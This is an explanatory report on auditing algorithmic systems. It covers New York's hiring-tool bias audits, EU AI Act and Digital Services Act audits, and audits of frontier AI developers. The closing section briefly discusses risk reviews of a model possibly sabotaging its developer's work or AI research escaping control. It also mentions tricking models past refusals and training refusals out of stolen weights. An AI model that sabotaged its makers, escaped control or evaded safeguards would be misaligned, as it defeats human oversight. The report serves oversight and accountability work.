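An auditor can usually find out how many of the applicants whose sex is unknown advanced, and Gerchick and colleagues want audits to report this. But the number alone can still leave a wide range of possible ratios. If 12 of the 30 advanced and all 30 were women, the women's rate would be 52 ÷ 130 and the ratio would be 0.8 again. If the 12 who advanced were men and the 18 who did not were women, the ratio would be 0.61. To narrow the range reliably, the auditor needs to know these applicants' demographics, and DCWP does not allow auditors to guess them from names or other clues. The ban prevents errors and some manipulation, but it leaves auditors few ways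 to get the missing data.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

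The students said the search was frustrating. In searches that turned up no notice, they clicked through an average of 17 pages. Employers put the documents in page footers, in career FAQs, or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not apply to its tool.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, however. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations:

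- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It informs applicants by post or email, so no notice appears on its website.
- It has published the documents where nobody can find them.

An employer may have lawful or unlawful reasons for not posting an audit, and an outsider cannot tell which apply. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but could not calculate what share of the employers subject to the law had done so. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

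The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told another research team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

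Employers have a reason to withhold unfavourable audits. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC bring a case, and the law does not protect employers from that. A lawyer might well advise a client to risk a city fine rather than supply evidence for a federal lawsuit. The public would then see mostly favourable audits, even if every published figure were accurate. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that this happened, but they found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

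### The contents of 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues, including Danaé Metaxa, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. DCWP had no public collection of these documents, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so only people who had saved a copy could still see the earlier results.

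In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, whereas the earlier figure of nine in 386 counts individual ratios, and one audit can contain many. An audit with every category in DCWP's example contains 23 ratios. If nine in every 386 ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42 per cent of such audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, both of which the city requires. Comparisons by sex alone would have missed them.

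Some of the ratios did not follow the city's definition. A ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did. The auditors had often left some groups out when choosing the group for comparison, which can make a tool look fairer. For example, if a small group has a selection rate of 60 per cent and a larger one 50 per cent, a third group with a rate of 42 per cent has a ratio of 0.70. If the auditor leaves out the small group, the third group's ratio rises to 0.84 and passes the four-fifths rule.

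Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that these applicants resembled the others. Both figures show how often the published data cannot rule out a ratio below 0.8, not how many tools are biased.

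### Random scores and pooled data

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning the tool's results for real applicants. If there are too few results, the auditor may use test data. DCWP has deliberately set no standards for test data, to leave room for new methods. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some of them, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to put half of every group above the median and give ratios close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Such audits provide almost no evidence about a tool, but an employer can still post one as its bias audit.

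Historical data can also mislead, because employers may pool them. Suppose one firm contributes 250 men and 250 women to a pool of 50,000 applicants, half of them women. The tool advances 40 per cent of the firm's men and 20 per cent of its women, a ratio of 0.5. At the other firms, it advances 40 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and every firm can publish it. The rule does not require the firms to use the tool for the same kind of job or with the same cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies appeared to have posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue.

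Many summaries also lacked basic facts. In 86 per cent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. In 62 per cent, they could not identify the job, which employers do not have to disclose.

Despite these gaps, some auditors and vendors made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. The law does not define a pass, so auditors can set their own standard for one. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing result. These claims show how audit washing can work in practice.

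### The Comptroller checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. He judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but it had received very few and had not tried to find out why. To test the complaint process, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline. The helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the test calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

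Complaints would probably be few even with a perfect helpline, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know about. An employer that ignores the law sends no notice, so complaints are most likely to concern employers that have disclosed something.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how the companies had published the results. DCWP would have to investigate these before it could impose fines, but the difference between the two counts is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it had not properly used either.

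The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had published something, so DCWP had checked employers that had made some effort to comply. It could have learned more from those that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to start investigations on its own, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The auditors looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. DCWP had not pursued these cases or complaints.

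### The city's response and 2026

DCWP replied that it had limited resources, which is a fair point, and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence tells us little, because a department that receives few complaints and seldom looks for violations will not find much evidence of them.

It agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better records and more help from the technology office. It also promised to monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff found, though it might look at some.

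These promises should improve the reviews that DCWP already does, but they would do little about employers that stay silent, which is the larger gap. Timko and Schmidt are more hopeful and expect more structured enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCI had also carried out about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

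Sam Levine has since become DCWP's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, describes how he has spent his first ten months applying the tougher approach he developed at the FTC. DCWP also has more money and staff, and WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement. This makes action on hiring tools more likely but not certain, because the department has many other laws to enforce, from consumer protection to workers' rights. The city is also developing a wider strategy to regulate how AI affects workers and consumers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

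### Has the law been worth it?

Wright and colleagues criticise the law severely but also make a good case for it. An employer that has to commission an audit must find out which tools it uses, collect the results and discuss whether it needs the tools at all. At least one employer stopped using such tools in New York. The law also created work for auditors, who can try out methods on real products. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations in their collection, and without the law they would have had very few audits to study.

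The public data have revealed racial disparities, faulty calculations and useless test data. But employers choose whether to disclose, so the data cannot show how common biased tools are or whether hiring has become fairer.

The argument about the auditing trade is weaker. A market of auditors is useful to the public only if careful auditors do better in it than careless ones, and employers in New York have little reason to prefer careful ones. Employers choose their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat used to, and the city does not assign auditors or routinely repeat their work. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies was a rare exception. Impact ratios are easy to recalculate, so DCWP could demand the underlying data from a random sample of employers each year and check the calculations.

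Critics also object that the audits measure too little, even when auditors do them well. The law covers race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rule does not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have carried out audits under this law, argues that mathematical measures alone cannot capture the effects of bias.

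An impact ratio also doesn't show whether a tool can identify good employees. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would get ratios near 1 in any large sample. Another tool might get a low ratio because it tests a skill the job requires, but an auditor would have to examine the job to find out.

The law also doesn't require employers to measure the bias of their human recruiters, though Wright and colleagues think it should. During the public consultation, one commenter described recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds and decide on instinct, with no record of their reasons. If an employer replaced a tool that had an impact ratio of 0.75 with recruiters whose ratio was 0.6, the bias would get worse, but the employer would no longer need an audit. Amsterdam, by contrast, measured its caseworkers' bias before it tested its welfare model.

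Wright and colleagues suggest a pass mark for the audits, while admitting that any number would be arbitrary. A pass mark alone could make matters worse, because employers with poor results would have even more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. Auditors could still reach a mark such as 0.8 by choosing favorable data or leaving out a group.

It would be better to start with who has to comply. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool. With both changes, DCWP could treat unregistered use of a scoring tool as a violation without having to establish how much the employer relied on it.

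## European Union rules: self-assessment, outside certification and yearly platform audits

The European Union has adopted a register similar to the one Gerchick and colleagues want for New York. Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, companies that make software for screening job applicants will have to check it against a list of legal requirements and enter it in an EU database before selling it. In most cases, nobody outside the company has to confirm the result. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an outside auditor every year.

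### Which systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or starts using it under its own name. A city that builds its own welfare model is therefore both provider and deployer. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Many of these fall within eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, hiring and border control. The rest are in products that already need safety certification under EU law, such as many medical devices.

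Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the relevant provision, sets out who does the checking:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
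| Systems in the other seven areas: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

A notified body is a certification organisation that a national authority has approved. The auditors of New York's hiring tools need no such approval. The provider can normally choose any notified body and pays for the work, so the assessment is a commissioned audit.

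Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows them, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. A provider of biometric systems needs a notified body while the standards are missing, but can assess itself once they are complete if it applies all of them. Progress on standards may therefore reduce outside scrutiny of face recognition.

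### Self-assessment, step by step

Suppose a Dutch city built a welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check under these rules. It would first decide whether the model was high-risk. A provider may exempt a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so the city probably could not use it. A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed in 2025 to drop the registration requirement, but legislators kept a simpler version. Registration gives outsiders some chance of spotting systems wrongly classified as low-risk, a problem that worried the Netherlands Court of Audit.

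The city would then have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. It would also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as testing, handling data and reporting incidents.

The assessment, which the Act calls internal control, has three parts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the documentation matches how it developed the system and how it plans to monitor it.

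Finally, the city would sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark, register the model and keep the documents for ten years. It would have to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. If a model keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

This procedure would probably not have stopped Smart Check before its pilot. The corrected model looked fair in internal tests, so Amsterdam could have signed the declaration in good faith. The Act requires providers to monitor a system after launch, which should eventually expose a bias like the one in the pilot. But the Act sets no fairness metric or maximum gap between groups, so the city would still have chosen its own test.

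A 2026 amendment to the Act made one kind of bias test easier. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Many of New York's audits were inconclusive because they lacked such data. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would let a company's staff compare error rates by ethnicity but stop a hired auditor from repeating the comparison on the same records.

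### What a notified body examines

A notified body checks much the same things as a provider would, but it can refuse to issue a certificate. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and later checks that the provider still follows its own procedures. It may inspect the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can see the model's parameters only if every other reasonable way of checking has failed. A certificate for a system in one of the listed areas lasts at most four years.

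Treating white-box access as a last resort is reasonable if the assessor only wants to measure a gap between groups, but simulations by Goyal and colleagues suggest it is a poorer rule if the provider may be cheating.

If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the provider cannot choose the assessor. The market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, acts as the notified body. For these uses, it must be a data protection authority or a body with similar independence. It loses no fees by refusing a certificate, but it may later have to investigate a system it approved, and it may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

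The AI Act requires certification by an outside "notified body" only in limited cases. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can assess its own face recognition system, even if the customer is a police force. Policing tools that do not use biometrics never need a notified body under this part of the Act. For example, the maker of a tool that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend carries out its own assessment. The Dutch police's crime prediction system may not count as high-risk, since it predicts places and times instead of assessing individuals.

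The 2026 amendments changed who selects the assessor in some other cases. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems made by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns a notified body and the provider pays it. This stops providers from choosing their own assessors, one of the problems the Gujarat experiment addressed.

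### What public deployers must do

An assessment by the provider cannot cover everything that happens once a public agency starts using the system. Article 27 therefore requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in the listed areas. The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how staff will oversee it, and how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its approval. The same duty applies to banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness and to some insurers.

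Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system and may not use one that its provider has not registered. These rules could eventually produce a fuller list than the Dutch register or New York State's inventory. However, police and migration authorities register their systems in a section that the public cannot see.

The amendments let agencies reuse parts of the impact assessment they already do under data protection law, and the AI Office will provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. This will save work, but agencies may think less about their answers. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets for the same reason. Article 27 does not require agencies to consult a group like Amsterdam's Participation Council.

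### Later deadlines and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed areas, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without an assessment. Frequent software updates should limit this advantage, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to delay significant improvements. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. A welfare model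 that a city introduces in 2027 could run for about three years before the Act requires an assessment.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay, and countries had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies they need. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. So far only EN 18286 gives providers the presumption of conformity, which Digital Policy Alert dates from 14 October 2026. The other standards are still in development.

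EN 18286, which covers quality management, can help a provider show that it has a procedure for testing a model, but not that the model is accurate or treats people fairly. The standards for data, accuracy and risk management will therefore matter more if they set minimum results, which the forensic standard ASB 018 did not.

Companies have a strong interest in what those standards demand, and their experts help to write them. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how they are written. This matters because the committees will settle many of the criteria that legislators left vague, and outsiders can hardly object to a weak test if they learn of it only after publication.

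### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's audits have been running since 2024, so there is more evidence of how they work. They cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

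Article 37 requires each of these services to have, and pay for, an independent audit at least once a year. The audit firm must have no conflict of interest. It may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same service for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions and not influence their work.

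The auditors reach a conclusion on each obligation, from handling reports of illegal content to assessing "systemic risks" such as threats to elections. An opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that auditors must include recommendations with any opinion that is not positive. The company has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information.

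These rules are much stricter than New York's on independence, access and publication, but less definite about audit criteria. The DSA Observatory found that some reports disclose compliance benchmarks the platforms defined themselves, which at least lets readers judge whether those benchmarks are too easy to meet. Systemic risks are particularly hard to audit against a fixed standard because no single metric could cover risks as different as illegal content and gender-based violence. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare quantitative and qualitative methods for both.

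### Results of the first three rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most detailed count. KPMG sells DSA audits, so it benefits if they appear useful.

| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the count | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
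| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

For the first round, Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted 18 negative reports instead of 16, perhaps because it included reports whose auditors declined to give an overall opinion. In the second round, the pornography site Stripchat received the only positive overall opinion, and Snapchat received the only "positive with comments" opinion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX had not published their audits by December 2025.

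Readers learn little from a negative overall opinion, because one failed obligation is normally enough to produce it. If a platform had 50 obligations and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one independently, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The conclusions on single obligations are more informative. In the second round, auditors most often objected to how platforms inform people about decisions on content they reported and about ways to challenge those decisions. On this duty, 43 per cent of the conclusions were negative, up from 15 per cent a year earlier.

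The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because KPMG's percentages for individual obligations exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion. If auditors decline to judge the most disputed obligations, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platforms have changed nothing.

The third round came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their publication built an AI search tool to help people read them. This round's opinion counts will not be directly comparable with earlier ones because the audits cover more. Compact, in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expected them to cover a code of conduct on disinformation for the first time, along with new rules on data for researchers. Auditors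 could also use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting children as a benchmark.

### X's recommender system

The DSA sets rules for recommender systems, the algorithms that determine which posts or videos a person sees. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in plain language the main factors its algorithm uses and why some count for more than others. If it offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to choose between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

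X's second audit report covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and gives the tests and conclusions for each part of an article. According to KPMG, the auditor gave X no negative conclusion on any obligation, including the duties on recommender systems. No other service received a negative conclusion on those duties that year either, whereas between 13 and 25 per cent of the conclusions on them had been negative in the first round. The remaining criticism across the industry was that many platforms still explained too little about how much weight their recommender systems give each factor.

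A platform can list its ranking factors accurately and still mislead users if it leaves out their weights. For example, a hypothetical video app might tell users that it ranks videos by what they watch, like and follow, when viewing time makes up 80 per cent of the score and the other two factors 10 per cent each. A user who likes science videos won't understand why the feed keeps offering the car crashes they once paused to watch. An auditor can discover this by comparing the public explanation with the code. X's auditor had a legal right of access to data and staff that were unavailable to the code-level audit of X.

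But the auditor could confirm that the explanation is complete without learning whether the feed harms anyone. That would require another kind of test, such as running accounts that imitate teenagers for several weeks and recording what the app shows them. In November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change its main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). No recommender system had failed its audit a year earlier, but those audits checked compliance with Articles 27 and 38, which concern explanations and choices, while the complaint about TikTok concerned the feed's effect on its users.

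### Where the Commission disagreed with an auditor

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable record of the advertisements they show. X's second audit contained no negative conclusion on this duty, but in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its advertising archive lacked essential information and was difficult to access. It was the first fine under the act.

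The auditor and the Commission may have examined the archive at different times, and a "positive with comments" conclusion can include serious criticism. Even so, anyone who relied on the auditor's conclusion would have had little warning of the fine.

X had also replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025), FTI was more critical than most auditors, including on duties that the Commission was investigating. The DSA Observatory sees the switch as a way of avoiding FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but Article 37 lets a platform replace a strict auditor after one year, because it only limits how long a platform can keep one.

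BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, despite the favourable conclusions on individual obligations, because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Someone comparing the three services would think X had done worst, when the auditors had handled the uncertainty differently.

Such caution can leave readers without an overall verdict on platforms that regulators later find in breach of the law. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission found that Instagram and Facebook had broken the law with addictive features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. Eight months earlier, the apps' auditors had given no overall verdict. Auditors were capable of judging such designs, since a different platform's auditor had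 already given a negative conclusion partly because of infinite scrolling.

Auditors and the regulator have sometimes raised similar concerns. In the second round of audits, auditors criticised many platforms for making illegal content hard to report, for example by requiring people to log in first. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (December 2026) described EU action against Facebook and Instagram over a similar problem.

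Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the Commission will start with a platform's DSA risk assessment and audit when it examines AI built into a very large platform. This avoids duplicate work, but the audit will be of little use if the auditor has declined to reach a conclusion.

### The case for self-assessment

The DSA covers a few dozen services, few enough for outside firms to audit every year. There are far more high-risk AI systems. The Dutch central government alone reported hundreds of AI systems of all kinds, and the AI Act also covers hiring tools, exam software and credit models across 27 countries. If every high-risk system needed a certificate, providers could wait months for a notified body. Capacity is already a concern for regulated products, and the 2026 amendments let existing product certifiers assess AI for 18 months before they must apply for approval under the AI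 Act.

Cost is another argument for self-assessment. A large bank can afford a notified body, but a company with ten employees might abandon a useful product because of the fee. The provider also knows its system best and can repeat its tests with every update, while an outside assessor may see the system once in four years. Hiring an outsider does not guarantee a stricter verdict either, as X's audit showed.

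The main objection to self-assessment is that providers judge their own work when they have most to gain from a favourable result. Honest providers can also miss problems, as Rotterdam's internal auditors did. The public will be able to look up the declaration of conformity for most systems, but not the evidence behind it. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn that the maker considers its hiring software lawful, but not how often the software wrongly rejects people like them. DSA audits have faults, but they have at least given researchers material to examine and criticise.

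Self-assessment is easier to defend if providers expect somebody to check their work. National authorities will be able to demand a system's documentation and data sets, and its source code if these are not enough. They can order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. Fines for most violations can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a city that assesses its welfare model carelessly may face no fine.

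For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. A company that obstructs an investigation can face a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documents through the market surveillance authority.

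These powers are much greater than those of New York's DCWP, but they will achieve little if authorities mainly wait for complaints, as DCWP did. Investigations can also be slow. By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations under the DSA, but had concluded only three. It was dealing with a couple of dozen well-known services, whereas national authorities will be responsible for many more, most of them obscure.

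The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven listed areas without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. It can learn how well self-assessment prevents harm only if authorities examine the files of many providers, including providers nobody has complained about.

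## Audits of the most capable AI models

Hiring tools and welfare models each do a known job, so auditors can count their errors. The most capable AI models, called frontier models, can do thousands of jobs, and the harms that most worry their developers would be rare and severe, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Auditors can't wait for enough of these harms to occur to calculate an error rate, so they look mainly at the company, checking whether it takes the precautions it has promised and has good reasons to believe they work.

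Some audit criteria come from the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. These describe which abilities the developer would consider dangerous in a model and how it would respond. Anthropic, whose framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, also publishes risk reports in which it argues that its current models pose little risk, and an auditor can check whether the evidence supports that argument. Other criteria come from legislation, such as an Illinois law that will require yearly audits from 2028.

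An audit of this kind checks whether a developer kept its promises, while a capability test measures what a model can do. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a set of simulated cyberattacks until the developer has improved its monitoring. A tester finds that a new model completes 26 per cent. An auditor would ask whether the developer ran the test when it had promised to, whether the model had a fair chance to show its full ability, who saw the result, and whether the better monitoring was working before the release. The audit would not establish how dangerous the model is, since a developer can keep every promise in its framework and still have a dangerous model, or break them all without doing any harm because its model is weak.

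Most outside checks have been capability tests. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) list several specialist firms that test models for dangerous abilities, along with the security certificates developers obtain. They found little evidence that anyone checked how a developer governs itself or whether it follows its own framework. Outside checks also largely missed the risks from models a company uses internally before releasing them.

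### Internal audit that reports to the board

Gomez and colleagues, who work with the London organisation Arcadia Impact, propose that developers set up an internal audit function like those in banks and listed companies. The audit team in SMACTR depends on managers to act on its findings. Under this proposal, the head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, would report directly to the board, so a manager eager to launch a model could not set the findings aside without the board knowing.

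The audit team would first study how the company works, then identify and rank its risks and list everything it could examine. The chief audit executive would use this list to draw up a plan for the coming months and ask the board to approve it. SMACTR has no equivalent step. A board that wants to avoid bad news could still approve an undemanding plan.

Gomez and colleagues sort possible audits by what they examine, and rate how quickly each one goes out of date, how much it costs and how much it delays releases:

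| Level | Sample question | Goes out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the model's refusals hold up against a determined attacker? | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Could an employee copy an unreleased model without anyone noticing? | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can stop a release, and does the board hear about disputes? | Slowly | Low | Low |
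| All of these together | Would a dangerous test result reach someone with the power to act? | Slowly | High | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, but the reasoning is sound. People keep finding new ways to trick a model into answering forbidden questions, whereas a company seldom changes who may stop a release. No single level is enough, because even a model that refuses every dangerous request gives no protection if a thief copies its parameters and trains the refusals away. A company might also be tempted to audit only its governance, since that is cheap and causes no delays. The auditor could then confirm that the safety committee met before every launch without learning that it relied on a worthless test.

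The company could staff the audit team entirely with employees or hire an outside firm to do the whole job. Employees pose less of a security risk, but outsiders are more credible. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which an employee leads the team and brings in specialists. The employee can then decide who needs to see what. A specialist in corporate governance may need only policies, minutes and interviews, while one who tests safeguards may need logs and code, perhaps in a secure room and for a limited time.

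Annual audits are usual in other industries but suit the AI industry poorly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. For example, a team might review the board's role once a year, check safeguards at every release, and monitor access to unreleased models continuously.

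Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's eighth commitment, a signatory must make somebody responsible for assessing how well the company identifies, reduces and monitors severe risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company may choose an internal team or an outside firm. An internal audit function would be one way to meet this commitment, though the public might never see its findings.

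The main doubt is whether such an audit function could stay independent. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who warned that independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. If the founders dominate the board, an auditor who reports to it is not independent of the people who want to launch the model.

### METR's first reviews of 2026

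The best-documented outside audits of a frontier developer are by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". But its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit the definition of an audit used here, because METR compares the company's claims with the evidence and publishes a conclusion.

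In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR reviewed a February version and a revised March version, explained how its two reviews differed, and promised another review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its view. This matters because a company could otherwise cite a favourable review of a draft and publish something else.

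In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR judged that the report did "not adequately support its conclusion". Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detail. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of the work.

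If a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague and all of them say no, up to about 14 per cent of the whole staff might still say yes. A larger survey would narrow that range, but the researchers might all be wrong. METR pointed to its own earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

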